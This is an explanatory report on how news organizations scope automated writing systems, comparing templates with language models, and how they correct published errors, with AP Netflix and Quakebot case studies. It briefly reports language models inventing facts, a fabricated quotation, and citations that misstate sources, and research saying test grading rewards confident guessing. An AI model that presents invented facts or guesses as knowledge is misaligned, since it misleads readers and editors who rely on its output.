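# How News Organizations Limit Automated Writing Systems and Answer for Their Errors

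## Automated writing and the duties of a publisher

An automated writing system is software that produces finished or nearly finished prose. News organizations have published such text for decades, mostly on subjects with numerical data, such as weather, sports and company results. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reprints a typical example, which the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published on January 27, 2015. The story, headlined "Apple tops Street 1Q forecasts", gave Apple's quarterly profit as $18.02 billion, or $3.06 a share, compared with the $2.60 analysts had expected. It also gave revenue of $74.6 billion, which was above expectations, the company's forecast for the next quarter, and a line on the share price. The story carried no reporter's name, and a note at the end credited the text to Automated Insights, a software company,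 and the data to Zacks Investment Research.

A reader who found a wrong figure in that story might ask who wrote it, who checked it and who answers for it. According to the Associated Press, Zacks maintained the data, software from Automated Insights turned the data into a story within seconds, and AP and Automated Insights had worked out the structure of the stories beforehand. When the first of these stories appeared in July 2014, people checked all of them, AP editor Lou Ferrara said in Poynter's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. By January 2016, the *Guide* reports, AP was making only occasional spot checks. A reader could not tell from the note whether anyone had read the Apple story before release.

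Automated writing began decades before ChatGPT. An American government agency was generating weather forecasts from data in 1970, according to a timeline in Columbia Journalism Review. Regular use on a large scale came in the 1990s. Canadian weather offices adopted a system called FoG (for Forecast Generator) in 1991–92, and by 1994 it was producing 40 percent of the country's operational marine forecasts, according to *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System* (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994). Automated sports and financial stories spread from about 2010. That November, a company called StatSheet, later renamed Automated Insights, opened websites for 345 college basketball teams with stories written entirely by software, according to eSchool News' *When the software is the sportswriter* (2010). Forbes began publishing automated earnings previews in 2011. Language models, which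 compose new sentences in reply to a prompt, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The technology site CNET was an early adopter and had to correct many of its AI-drafted articles.

### How a template system produces text

A template system takes sentences that people wrote in advance and fills them with data, by rules that people also wrote. It needs structured data, meaning information in fixed fields, as in a spreadsheet. Suppose the results of an invented company, Halden Tools, arrive as one row:

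| Company | Quarter | Profit ($ million) | Forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Tools | second | 4.1 | 3.6 |

A template of two lines could turn the row into a story:

> [Company] reported a profit of $[profit] million for the [quarter] quarter. The result [beat / matched / missed] analysts' forecast of $[forecast] million.

The software copies the cells into the template's gaps and compares the two amounts to pick the verb. It produces "Halden Tools reported a profit of $4.1 million for the second quarter. The result beat analysts' forecast of $3.6 million." For a company that lost $2.0 million, it would write "a profit of $-2.0 million" unless the template's author had included a rule for losses.

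Larger systems do the same job in three steps. They choose the facts, choose how to word them, and produce grammatical sentences. *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter, 1996) set out these steps.

Choosing the facts means discarding most of the data. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a newborn baby's heart monitor, where the software has to pick out the few moments in a long trace when the heart slowed too much. In baseball, according to the *Guide*, the software looks for unusual events, outstanding performances and the decisive moment of the game, and ranks them by importance. People decide the ranking, because somebody has to specify that the team with the most runs wins, even if the other team had more hits, and somebody who knows the sport has to define what counts as newsworthy. The book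 chapter *Automated Content Production* lists some of the ready-made angles that such rules can select for a match report, including "heroic individual performance" and "came out of a slump".

The next step is choosing the words. Reiter's example uses "and" to join two short sentences about a patient, one on high blood pressure and one on low blood sugar. Other rules determine whether a footballer appears by full name or surname. Some of these choices affect meaning. Canadian forecasters wrote that winds would "strengthen" or "increase", but tended to reserve "strengthen" for high speeds, so FoG's builders set a wind speed at which the system switched from "increase" to "strengthen".

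The last step applies rules of grammar, such as making "boxes" the plural of "box" and using "am" with "I", and leaves little room for editorial judgment. In a small system, the second and third steps consist only of filling in blanks, which Reiter thought simpler and cheaper when only a few types of sentence were needed. Ken Schwencke, who wrote the programs behind the Los Angeles Times's automated earthquake and homicide reports, called the code "embarrassingly simple".

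This gives the people in charge a great deal of control, because they can read every sentence pattern before the system publishes anything and remove the ones they do not trust. FoG's builders studied more than 100,000 words of old forecasts and deliberately omitted sentences that called for deep meteorological reasoning, such as a prediction that fog would lift as the wind rose. Forecasters later pressed for some of the rare information to be restored, because unexpectedly high winds in an Arctic fjord matter to a ship. When a template system does print something false, staff can usually trace the error to a cell in the data or to a rule. In early 2015, the AP editor who oversaw the earnings stories told White in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that almost the only remaining errors came from numbers entered wrongly at the start. That was a little generous, since the *Guide* also found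 errors that arose because nobody had written a rule for an unusual event.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one word at a time instead of drawing on a stock of sentences. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When it writes, the model computes how probable each possible next word is, one is picked, and the process repeats with the longer text. It could produce too many sentences for anyone to list beforehand, and the same prompt can bring a different answer each time.

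In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in July, June and January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each answer had the right format, but none was based on a record of his birthday. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

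The same team, mostly researchers at OpenAI, explained the mechanism in a later paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that prediction training pushes a model toward such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof uses the model as a judge. Give it a mixture, half true statements and half random false ones, and count it as accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Its misclassification rate is the share of statements it judges wrongly. Then:

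error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and prediction training tends to keep δ small too. When both are small, a model that cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will write false ones at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies such statements. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

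A language model learns grammar and spelling well because their patterns recur everywhere. Clumsy prose in a human reporter's copy sometimes hints to an editor that the reporting is shaky too, but a model's invented date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

The theorem applies to a model that has only had prediction training, and later training can teach it to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have hindered this by grading their models on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess always scores at least as well. Models have still improved. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79 percent, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, meaning that when they failed to answer a question correctly,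 they gave a wrong answer 4 percent of the time and a partial answer or none the rest of the time.

An AI model's citations can also be wrong, even when it can search the web. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that in a test on research questions, web search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The model more often cited a source for something the source did not contain, though web search cut that rate from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

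A newsroom can also give a language model the Halden Tools row and ask for two sentences. Although this limits the input, the newsroom still has no list of the possible outputs, and the model may add a reason for the profit that isn't in the row.

### Reporters, editors and publishers

In an ordinary newspaper, the reporter gathers the facts and writes the story. An editor assigns it, asks how the reporter knows what it claims, changes the text and can refuse to run it. Larger papers also have copy editors, who check names, figures and style. The publisher is the company that issues the paper (the word can also mean the executive who runs it), and lawsuits usually name the company. A news agency's stories go through a further step, because each newspaper that takes them decides for itself whether to print them. Editorial responsibility is the duty to control what appears and to answer for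 it. The Associated Press (2006), in its statement of news values, refers to news reported "quickly, accurately and honestly", and editors spend much of their day making sure that speed doesn't lead to errors.

A byline names who reported a story, which need not be the person who typed it. Poynter's *AP retires 'Associated Press Writer' for the more platform-neutral 'Associated Press'* reproduces a staff memo in which the agency pointed out that a photographer had the byline on its coverage of a plane crash in India. The byline gives credit and tells readers whom to approach with a complaint. The editors who shaped the story usually go unnamed, and the publisher is responsible for it no matter who is named.

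When a published story is wrong, the newspaper prints a correction, a public notice that identifies the error and gives the right information. If the whole story is unsound, the newspaper may issue a retraction, which withdraws it from publication. Changing the text on a website without a notice is neither a correction nor a retraction, because people who read the first version are not told that it was wrong.

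Automation changes who does these jobs and when. With a template system, somebody writes the text weeks or months before the event, and much of the editing consists of revising and testing the rules. The data supplier does part of the reporter's work. A language model produces its wording only when someone asks for it, so nobody at the newspaper can approve it in advance. Human review, in which a person checks the substance of a text before publication and can change or reject it, then has to catch the errors that advance approval of the templates would have caught.

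### Cause, accountability and liability

Suppose a clerk at the data supplier types Halden's profit as 0.41 where the company reported 4.1. The template system follows its rules and produces two false sentences, one on the profit and one saying Halden missed its forecast. A newspaper publishes them, and a customer cancels a contract with Halden.

The clerk caused the error, and whoever at the newspaper decided against a check for implausible figures may have contributed. The newspaper is accountable, meaning it has a duty to answer publicly, because its readers have never heard of the supplier. It has to admit the mistake, correct it and explain how it happened. Legal liability is an obligation, enforceable in court, to compensate for or otherwise remedy a harm. Whether anyone owes Halden money depends on local law, and often on whether the statement damaged its reputation, how careful the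 newspaper was and what loss Halden can prove. The newspaper may well owe its readers a correction while owing Halden nothing. The supplier may have to reimburse the newspaper under their contract without saying anything publicly, and the clerk will probably never have to answer to readers or a court.

The *Guide to Automated Journalism* holds that a news organization should be able to explain how a story came about, and that "the computer did it" is no explanation. It places legal liability on "a natural person", either the publisher or whoever gave the software bad data. The guide is right not to place liability on the software, which has no money and cannot appear in court. But "a natural person" is too narrow, because it means a human being, and most publishers are companies, which can owe damages in their own right.

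When a publisher buys its writing software, at least two companies are involved. The developer (the "provider" in European Union law) builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to its own customers. For the Apple story, Automated Insights was the developer and AP was the deployer, although AP also did some of the developer's work by helping to design the stories. The Los Angeles Times wrote its earthquake program in-house, so it was both developer and deployer.

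A newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT has little say in how the system works, because OpenAI chose the training text and methods. The newspaper controls the prompt, any material supplied with it, and the decision to publish. If the draft contains an invented accusation against a real person, the newspaper can blame the model, and OpenAI can blame the newspaper for printing the accusation unchecked. When a member of the public asks ChatGPT a question directly, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and no editor reads the answer before the user does.

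## Limiting the system to particular tasks

A news organization that adopts an automated writing system has to decide what the system may write, from what material, and what must happen before readers see the result. Together these decisions make up the system's task scope, which has six parts:

- Permitted input is the material the system may draw on, such as one supplier's table of company results.
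- The task is what the system does with that material, such as reporting a result or translating an article.
- The form of output is the kind of text it produces, from a one-line headline to a full story.
- The trigger is the event that sets it going, usually the arrival of new data or a request from an employee.
- The audience is whoever receives the text, which may be the public, paying specialists or only the newsroom's own staff.
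- The condition of release is whatever must happen before that audience receives it, such as an editor's approval.

A limit on a system's tasks works only if employees can tell from it whether a particular use is allowed. A style rule instead governs wording. According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), the 2026 edition of AP's Stylebook, a writing manual for journalists, has a new entry on "AI agent" that advises writers to explain what the technology does when they use the term. A newsroom could follow that entry and still let an AI agent publish articles that nobody had read.

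A statement of good intentions can be mistaken for a limit on how AI is used. The line introducing Honolulu Civil Beat's *Civil Beat's Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes a newsroom watching AI "with curiosity — and caution", which doesn't tell an employee whether a chatbot may translate an article. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, found that such policies tend to emphasize values and principles and do not often give practical guidance. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) includes both. It promises that journalists "remain responsible for everything we produce and publish", which assigns responsibility but doesn't rule out any uses. It then lists summarizing, transcribing and translating as approved uses and leaves a blank for the newsroom to add its own. Once completed, the list limits at least the tasks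 for which staff may use AI.

### AP's earnings stories

The earnings stories that AP began to automate in July 2014 had limits of all six kinds. The input was Zacks's data on company results. The task was to report those results and compare them with forecasts, in a short story with a fixed structure. A company's release of its quarterly results triggered the process. The story reached AP's wire, the feed to its member newspapers and other customers, five or ten minutes later, or sometimes an hour, according to *Automated Content Production*. The readers were mostly small investors and people interested in a local company.

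AP tested its system for about a year and a half before publishing anything, then published for about three months with people checking the stories before it let the software run by itself. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that Lou Ferrara, the managing editor, began testing in December 2012, but the system was not ready for what he called "semi-live testing" until the summer of 2014. In that stage, journalists compared the stories with the companies' press releases and fixed errors before publishing. The five reporters on the project looked for everything they would look for in a colleague's copy, from misspellings to wrong sums. In October 2014, the stories began to go directly to the wire.

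From the launch, each story ended with a note that it "was generated automatically", Poynter found. AP later added links to an explanation of the process, and encouraged but did not require newspapers that used the stories to include the links.

Before automation, AP's reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter, and one of them compared the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis". Beaujon (2014) reported that AP planned to increase the number to as many as 4,400. The automated system was producing more than 3,000 a quarter by early 2015 and 3,700 later that year. Ferrara estimated that it had freed about a fifth of staff time.

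By AP's own account, the system also made fewer mistakes than people had. The editor Philana Patterson told White that testing turned up "a fair number of errors", but that by early 2015 AP had "far fewer errors" than when reporters wrote the stories by hand. Lisa Gibbs, another AP business editor, also put the error rate below that of human reporters and said the software makes no typing or arithmetic mistakes. Neither gave a figure. Because AP was now publishing ten times as many stories, a fall in the total number of errors would mean the rate had dropped by more than nine-tenths, but if only the rate had fallen, AP might have been publishing more wrong stories than before. Beaujon noted that AP had recently helped to finance Automated Insights, so it was not a neutral judge. The claim is still plausible for the mistakes Gibbs mentioned, because reporters had been doing all the calculations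 themselves.

AP widened the system's scope gradually. It added descriptions of each company's business, then companies' forecasts for their next quarter. In early 2015 it was testing results from Canadian and European companies before offering them to customers. Each addition needed new data and new sentences, which gave editors a chance to test the system again.

Even a system this narrow affected stock trading. *Automated Content Production* describes a study of 2,433 companies on US exchanges whose earnings AP had not covered before October 2014. A year later, about two-thirds of them had received automated stories. Their shares were easier to buy and sell, and their trading volume had risen by about 11 percent relative to the companies still without coverage. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the stories may not account for the whole gap. Heavier trading also does not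 show that the stories were accurate. Still, it is striking that a few templated sentences could have such an effect when they contained little that an investor could not have found in the company's own release. A wrong figure in one of those stories could presumably affect trading too.

### Terminal headlines and local football

Bloomberg and Reuters set a very different scope for automated reporting of the same company results. Both sell information terminals to stock traders. When a company issues its results, their software extracts the figures from the document, puts them into a fixed template and publishes a headline almost instantly, without a human check. *Automated Content Production* gives the example "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14." Extracting a figure from a press release is riskier than copying it from a table, because companies lay out their releases differently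 and often give more than one version of their profit. Traders accept the risk because they can profit by getting the number before others do, and a human check would remove most of the speed advantage they pay for.

That argument applies only to traders. A professional with a terminal can open the company's release a few seconds later, but someone who reads an AP story in a local paper the next morning will probably never look at the original. AP's readers gained nothing from getting a headline within milliseconds, so AP had no comparable reason to skip the checks at the start. Speed can also matter to the public, because reports like the Los Angeles Times's earthquake stories can alert people to danger.

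The Swedish local media company Östgöta Media launched the website Klackspark in 2016 to cover every local football match in the province of Östergötland, which has six divisions of local men's football and four of women's. Software turns the data from each match into a report of about 100 words, with the goals, the teams' history and their places in the league, and publishes it directly. The software also alerts the site's fourteen sports reporters when something unusual happens in a lower division. After one alert, about a girl who had scored ten goals in a match, a reporter phoned her and wrote an article that became one of the site's most read that week.

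The alerts need much less protection against error because they go only to reporters. If an alert is false, a reporter makes an unnecessary telephone call. A false match report reaches the players and their families, although naming the wrong goalscorer in a sixth-division match usually does little damage.

| Part of the scope | AP earnings stories, from October 2014 | Bloomberg and Reuters headlines | Klackspark |
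|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted input | Zacks's data | Companies' earnings releases | Data on local matches |
| Task | Report results and compare them with forecasts | Compare one result with expectations | Report the match and flag unusual events |
| Form of output | Short story | One line | Report of about 100 words, or an alert |
| Trigger | Quarterly results | Quarterly results | New match data |
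| Audience | Newspapers and their readers | Traders | Public for reports, reporters for alerts |
| Condition of release | No routine human check | No human check | No human check for reports |

### Keeping a language model to its task

None of these systems could have written about anything outside its task. If someone had given AP's earnings software a court judgment, it would have produced nothing, or nonsense, because it had no sentences about courts. It could still get an earnings story wrong, as it did with Netflix in 2015.

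A language model is not limited to one task. The same assistant that summarizes an article will write a court report or a poem if someone asks for one, so a newsroom that wants it to do only one job has to restrict it from outside. The newsroom can set rules about what employees may ask for and build software that restricts their requests. For example, a button might send the model only the paper's own article with a fixed instruction, and discard any reply that contains a number missing from the article. An editor who reads the result has to catch whatever gets past the rules and the software.

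Rules also confine a template system, since people wrote every one of its sentences. Those rules are the whole system, so it can't write without them, whereas a language model keeps writing, with fewer limits, if someone deletes the rules around it. Each kind of limit on a language model can also fail without anyone noticing. An employee can ignore a rule, the model can depart from a fixed instruction, and a tired editor can miss an invented detail.

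A newsroom could use software to limit a language model so tightly that it behaves much like a template system. In 2013 Thomson Reuters demonstrated a research system that extracted templates from a collection of existing texts and then chose the best one for each sentence in turn. A language model could make that choice. Every sentence would come from an approved list, so the model could pick the wrong one but could not make one up. Few newsrooms are likely to want this, because they would lose most of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

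The ordinary limits are most likely to work when the task is summarizing the paper's own article, because editors have already checked the text and every claim in the summary should have a counterpart in it. If the article says only that Halden Tools made a profit of $4.1 million, and the summary adds "on strong demand", an editor can check the article and see that it doesn't mention demand. Omissions are harder to spot. An older method, extractive summarization, copies the most representative sentences from a text, so it cannot invent one, but it may copy an accusation and leave out the denial. Neville Mehta of Law Street Media, a publisher that used summarizing software to turn articles into short videos, complained that the result was sometimes shorter but "not doing the original piece justice", and said staff did a good deal of editing by hand.

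Translation is even more constrained, because each sentence should have an equivalent in the original and an added one stands out. But it is hard to find someone to check the translation, since that person must know both languages, and a newsroom with many such people has less need of the software. If a model turns "the alleged thief" into "the thief", it changes a careful report into an accusation, and an editor who knows only one of the languages is unlikely to notice because the sentence still reads well.

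Drafting from a press release removes much of this protection. The company wrote the release to present itself well, and nobody at the newspaper has checked it. A draft can match the release in every sentence and still be one-sided or false. The terminals start from the same kind of document, but the IBM headline has room only for a name, a verdict and three numbers. A language model can also repeat the release's adjectives and the chief executive's explanation of a bad quarter.

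Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, works in roughly this way. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* quotes a Wall Street Journal profile in which Lichtenberg uploads press releases or analysts' notes, prompts an AI tool for an article, then edits and publishes it. He has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, seven of them on one Wednesday in February. Such stories brought in nearly 20 percent of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. He checks the original documents and asks companies for comment, though he admits that his process is less thorough than a magazine fact-checker's. For some stories, he writes a headline and asks Perplexity, an AI search service, or Google's NotebookLM to write something based on it. In those cases there is no firm limit on the material the tool uses, and accuracy depends almost entirely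 on Lichtenberg's checks.

### What four newsrooms allow

News organizations write these rules for themselves. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) notes that they also drafted policies when blogs and social media arrived, but that AI affects how journalists produce their work as well as how they distribute it. The policies of AP, The New York Times, the BBC and OPB, a regional public broadcaster in Oregon, restrict different aspects of how these systems may be used.

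The Associated Press (AP) has changed its limits the most. In 2023 it let staff experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and told them to treat its output as unvetted source material. The July 2026 revision, summarized in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), lets journalists use AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries, grammar and spelling. They may also use it for headlines and story summaries, which readers see. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgment, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

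AP had sent its earnings stories to the wire for years without such a review. The difference is that AP could approve and test the templates for those stories in advance, which it cannot do with a language model's headlines.

The New York Times opened a set of AI tools to its newsroom in February 2025, including Echo, a new internal tool, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools*. Staff could use AI to suggest headlines, interview questions and edits, to analyze the paper's own documents and images, and to write summaries, quizzes and social media posts. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that they could not use it to draft or significantly revise an article.

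The word "significantly" leaves much to the reporter's judgment. *New York Times adopts generative AI tools for journalists* includes a request to make a paragraph tighter among its sample prompts. A reporter could submit an article's twenty paragraphs one at a time and have the whole article revised without using a forbidden prompt. Software that handles one paragraph at a time would not detect this, so the limit depends on the reporter's restraint and on an editor noticing.

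The Times has a much stricter rule for freelancers. In May 2026 it warned them that it prohibits AI tools that "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing", according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). A staff reporter may therefore use an approved tool to tighten a paragraph, but a freelancer may not use any tool to do so. The paper has some reason to treat them differently, because it chooses its employees' tools and knows much less about how a freelancer works. But employees make the same mistakes: earlier that month, the Times had corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief that contained a quotation fabricated by AI.

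The BBC limits generative AI mainly by the kind of content. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* reported that BBC guidance forbids staff to use it for factual research or news stories, which would exclude even the early research that AP permits. In an interview with the EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, the BBC called its approach conservative. It had just examined four AI assistants and found factual errors, missing context and confusion of opinion with fact, with none of the four much better than the others. It still thought that summaries and reformatting could bring "real value". A summary of a news story is also news content, so the BBC's distinction must rest on the input, which for a summary is something that journalists have already finished.

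OPB mainly limits what goes into the system. To protect sources, its staff do not upload unpublished reporting, interview transcripts, reporters' notes or off-the-record conversations to public AI systems. The rule does little for accuracy and may even reduce it slightly, because it withholds the notes and transcripts that would give a public chatbot the best basis for a summary. For accuracy, OPB relies on people to review AI output for missing context and misleading framing.

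AP, the Times and the BBC all permit summaries, which editors can most easily check against the source. They are strictest about drafting. The Times and the BBC prohibit it for news, and MediaPost does not list it among AP's uses.

### The case against narrow limits

The main drawback of limiting AI to a few tasks is that some news goes unreported. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) published internal messages from Aimee Rinehart, AP's senior product manager for AI, who told colleagues that local newsrooms are so short of money that they are looking for help in every direction, and that "Resistance is futile." Rinehart suggested that reporters could attend events, collect quotations and have a language model write the story, and said many editors would prefer the result to a human-written article. The Cleveland Plain Dealer already works partly in this way, and its editor says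 AI has helped it cover counties it might otherwise ignore.

Template systems recover some of this lost coverage without loosening any limits. In 2016 the Washington Post used one to report on elections in every state, after previously covering about 15 percent of congressional races. At RADAR, a British project that localizes stories from public data, four writers could produce fifteen templates a week, and each template could generate 250 local versions, for a total of 3,750 stories. Robbie Allen, the chief executive of Automated Insights, told Poynter that his company wanted "a million pieces of content with one individual reading each copy". A mistake in such a story misleads very few people, but there are also very few readers who might report it.

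But template systems can only cover what someone has recorded as data, such as the goals in a football match or the votes in an election. A council argument over a new road produces little data that a template can use, and Rinehart's proposal could save this kind of local news. If a newsroom has no reporter to spare for the writing, the realistic alternative to an AI draft may be no article at all, which makes a flat ban on drafting hard to defend. But using AI where no one else is reporting is risky, because if the model misstates a councillor's position, no rival report will contradict it.

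Some AP journalists found Rinehart's messages insulting. One wrote, "Strong reporting and clear writing are the lifeblood of journalism." AP said the discussion did not reflect its overall position. Tani thinks drafting is currently among the least useful things AI can do for a newsroom, and that transcription, research and large-scale summarizing are more useful because they let journalists do what they otherwise could not. That seems right for a large newsroom like the Times, which has plenty of people who can write, but it is less convincing for a paper with three reporters.

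CNTI warns that policy lags behind technical development and that research on policy lags even further. AP banned publishable AI content when language models made many more errors than the best ones do now, and it has since relaxed the ban. To keep up, AP reviews its AI guidelines monthly and updates them every six months, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. Customers can also slow changes to the rules. When AP first adopted language models, some of its members and customers demanded "nothing that AI has touched" in their feeds.

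A better model is a good reason to reconsider limits, but general test scores are a poor guide to which ones to relax. AP became confident in its earnings system by comparing the stories with press releases for months before it dropped the check. A newsroom could test summaries or drafts from council meetings the same way, by counting the errors its editors find and loosening the condition of release only when the count is low enough for that audience. AP's earnings templates stayed the same until AP or its suppliers changed them, but the developer of a language model may replace it every few months, so a newsroom that had dropped its checks after testing one version would have to test the next.

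## Published errors and their correction

Testing catches many errors, but a system that writes thousands of stories will sooner or later publish a false one. The newsroom then has to correct the text and keep the error from recurring, which is much easier once staff know where it came from. Most errors have one of four origins:

- The data are wrong, and the system follows its rules and turns them into a false sentence, as when the clerk typed Halden's profit as 0.41.
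- Something happens for which nobody wrote a rule. According to *Automated Content Production*, Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times's earthquake program, once missed a noticeable earthquake in the Pacific because it lay outside the area the program covered, and staff had to extend the area.
- A template contains a mistake, such as a rule that picks "beat" when the profit is below the forecast. Every story that uses the rule is then wrong.
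- A language model invents something, even though its data and instructions were sound.

An error can have more than one origin. For example, every number behind the best-known mistake in AP's automated earnings stories had once been correct.

### Netflix's share split

On July 15, 2015, Netflix announced better results than analysts had expected, and its shares rose by about 10 percent that evening. But AP's automated story was headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", according to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. Business Insider's *Humans* quoted another false statement from the story, "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year", when the shares had roughly doubled.

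The cause was a share split. Netflix (2015) had announced in June that shareholders would receive six additional shares for each one they held, and that trading at the new price would begin on July 15, the day it also released its results. A split multiplies the number of shares without changing the value of the company, so each new share was worth about a seventh of an old one. Someone with one share worth about $700 on Tuesday had seven worth about $98 each on Wednesday.

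Two prices are enough to reproduce the mistake. PortfolioSavvy's market data page, *NETFLIX INC*, lists a share price of $341.61 at the end of 2014. In *Correction*, AP technology writer Michael Liedtke reported that the shares rose $9.71 to $107.84 on July 15 after the results came out, so they had closed at $98.13.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One new share with one old share | 98.13 ÷ 341.61 = 0.287 | Down 71 percent |
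| Seven new shares with the old share they replaced | (7 × 98.13) ÷ 341.61 = 2.01 | Up 101 percent |

The headline was wrong in the same way. Netflix had earned 6 cents a share, and the story compared this with a forecast of 32 cents. Splinter explained that analysts had made that forecast for the old shares. Divided by seven, it is about 4.6 cents, and other news outlets gave the forecast as 4 cents, so Netflix had beaten it on either figure. The rule that chose between "beat" and "miss" worked as intended, but the two numbers it used were not comparable.

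On the day of the error, Lou Ferrara of AP told Splinter that he did not yet know the cause. *Automated Content Production* later attributed the 71 percent error to the stock split, for which the software had no rule. That makes it mainly an unforeseen event, although a supplier that adjusted its old prices and forecasts for the split would also have prevented it. Only the software was unprepared, since AP's own reporters knew the split was coming. Three weeks ahead, the Associated Press' *Netflix to execute 7-for-1 stock split next month* (2015) warned that the share price would "drop sharply". Apparently nobody connected that article with the earnings system.

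Liedtke's story, which he wrote himself, also needed a correction about the split. It was right about the share price, which had more than doubled that year, but it put the split in the previous week, although the first day of trading after it was that Wednesday. Ferrara said that if the software had used the wrong numbers, this was "no different than when a human makes an error". That is fair for someone reading a single story, but the software would have repeated the Netflix mistake whenever another company split its shares, until somebody intervened. Liedtke's mistake affected one sentence in one story, and didn't make a colleague any more likely to get another company's split wrong.

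By the time of *Automated Content Production*, AP's remedy included having an editor on its breaking news desk track share splits and companies that moved their headquarters, which took about two hours a month. AP also had an automatic check that alerted an editor to wild anomalies, such as a share price falling by 90 percent. If 90 percent was the actual threshold, the check would have missed Netflix's seven-for-one split, which cut the price by about 86 percent. A lower threshold would catch more splits but would also stop more true stories about companies in trouble. AP kept the sentence that had gone wrong. Its later automated story *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* makes the same comparison with the start of the year, this time showing a fall of 14 percent.

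### The earthquake of 1925

Quakebot takes the details of an earthquake from a US Geological Survey alert and puts them into a story template. In June 2017 it produced a story about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had actually happened 92 years earlier.

The error began when researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) corrected an official database on June 21, 2017. A seismologist in Santa Barbara had noticed that it gave the wrong location for the earthquake of June 29, 1925, which killed thirteen people. Egill Hauksson, a Caltech seismologist, said the researchers had entered the new location correctly, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California*. But the scripts that send out alerts relied on Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. Somewhere in the conversion 1925 "became 2025", so the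 system treated the old earthquake as a new one.

The USGS notification service emailed an alert to its subscribers at 4:49 p.m., according to *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the agency's public list of its serious mistakes. A copy posted by a reader in a discussion of Boing Boing's *LA Times accidentally reports 6.8 earthquake in Santa Barbara* gives the date as June 29, 2025, eight years in the future, and ends with a warning that no seismologist had reviewed the alert. CBS News noted that reporters knew these emails well and often started their coverage from them despite the warning.

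At 4:52 p.m., the Los Angeles Times had a story and a tweet up mistakenly reporting a massive earthquake in California, according to *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News. People who saw them started looking for anyone who had felt shaking.

The withdrawals took longer. The Times marked its report as erroneous at 4:55, three minutes after publishing it, according to a list of timed updates that iMediaEthics copied from the article. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) reports that the Times retracted the story after 20 minutes. Perhaps the Times added a line at 4:55 and withdrew the rest later. It also deleted the tweet and posted a new one saying that it had done so and that the earthquake had happened in 1925. In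 another tweet, it explained that an algorithm wrote the stories from USGS alerts and that this alert had been wrong. The USGS said on Twitter soon after the alert that it was a false alarm, and put a fuller statement on its website within half an hour. Its email subscribers, who had received the false alert first, didn't get a correction by email for about an hour.

Accounts conflict on whether an editor approved the story. A spokesperson for the Times told iMediaEthics that "an editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published", and Slate had described the same arrangement in 2014. The Washington Post and Gizmodo Australia (2017) both reported that the paper had published the story automatically. The paper's tweets fit either account, because in them the paper called only the tweet "automated" and said that Quakebot automatically "writes" stories, without saying who publishes them. The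 timing also fits both, since an editor can approve a few templated sentences in three minutes. The spokesperson was best placed to know the paper's rule, but described the usual practice, which may not have been followed on June 21. Most likely the rule existed, and either the story bypassed it or somebody approved the draft without opening the alert. Such an approval would not have been a full review, because an editor who checked the substance would have had to notice the year.

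The USGS said it would modify its software. An official, Bob DeGroot, told iMediaEthics that it had also added a "human element", so that a person would have to confirm such alerts. The agency notes in its list of mistakes that, in its experience, stricter standards also hold back reports of real earthquakes. Such checks also don't stop every false report. In March 2020, seismic waves from a large earthquake off Russia led the agency's system in Northern California to register a nonexistent local one, and an analyst who was saving the data for review accidentally released it to the public.

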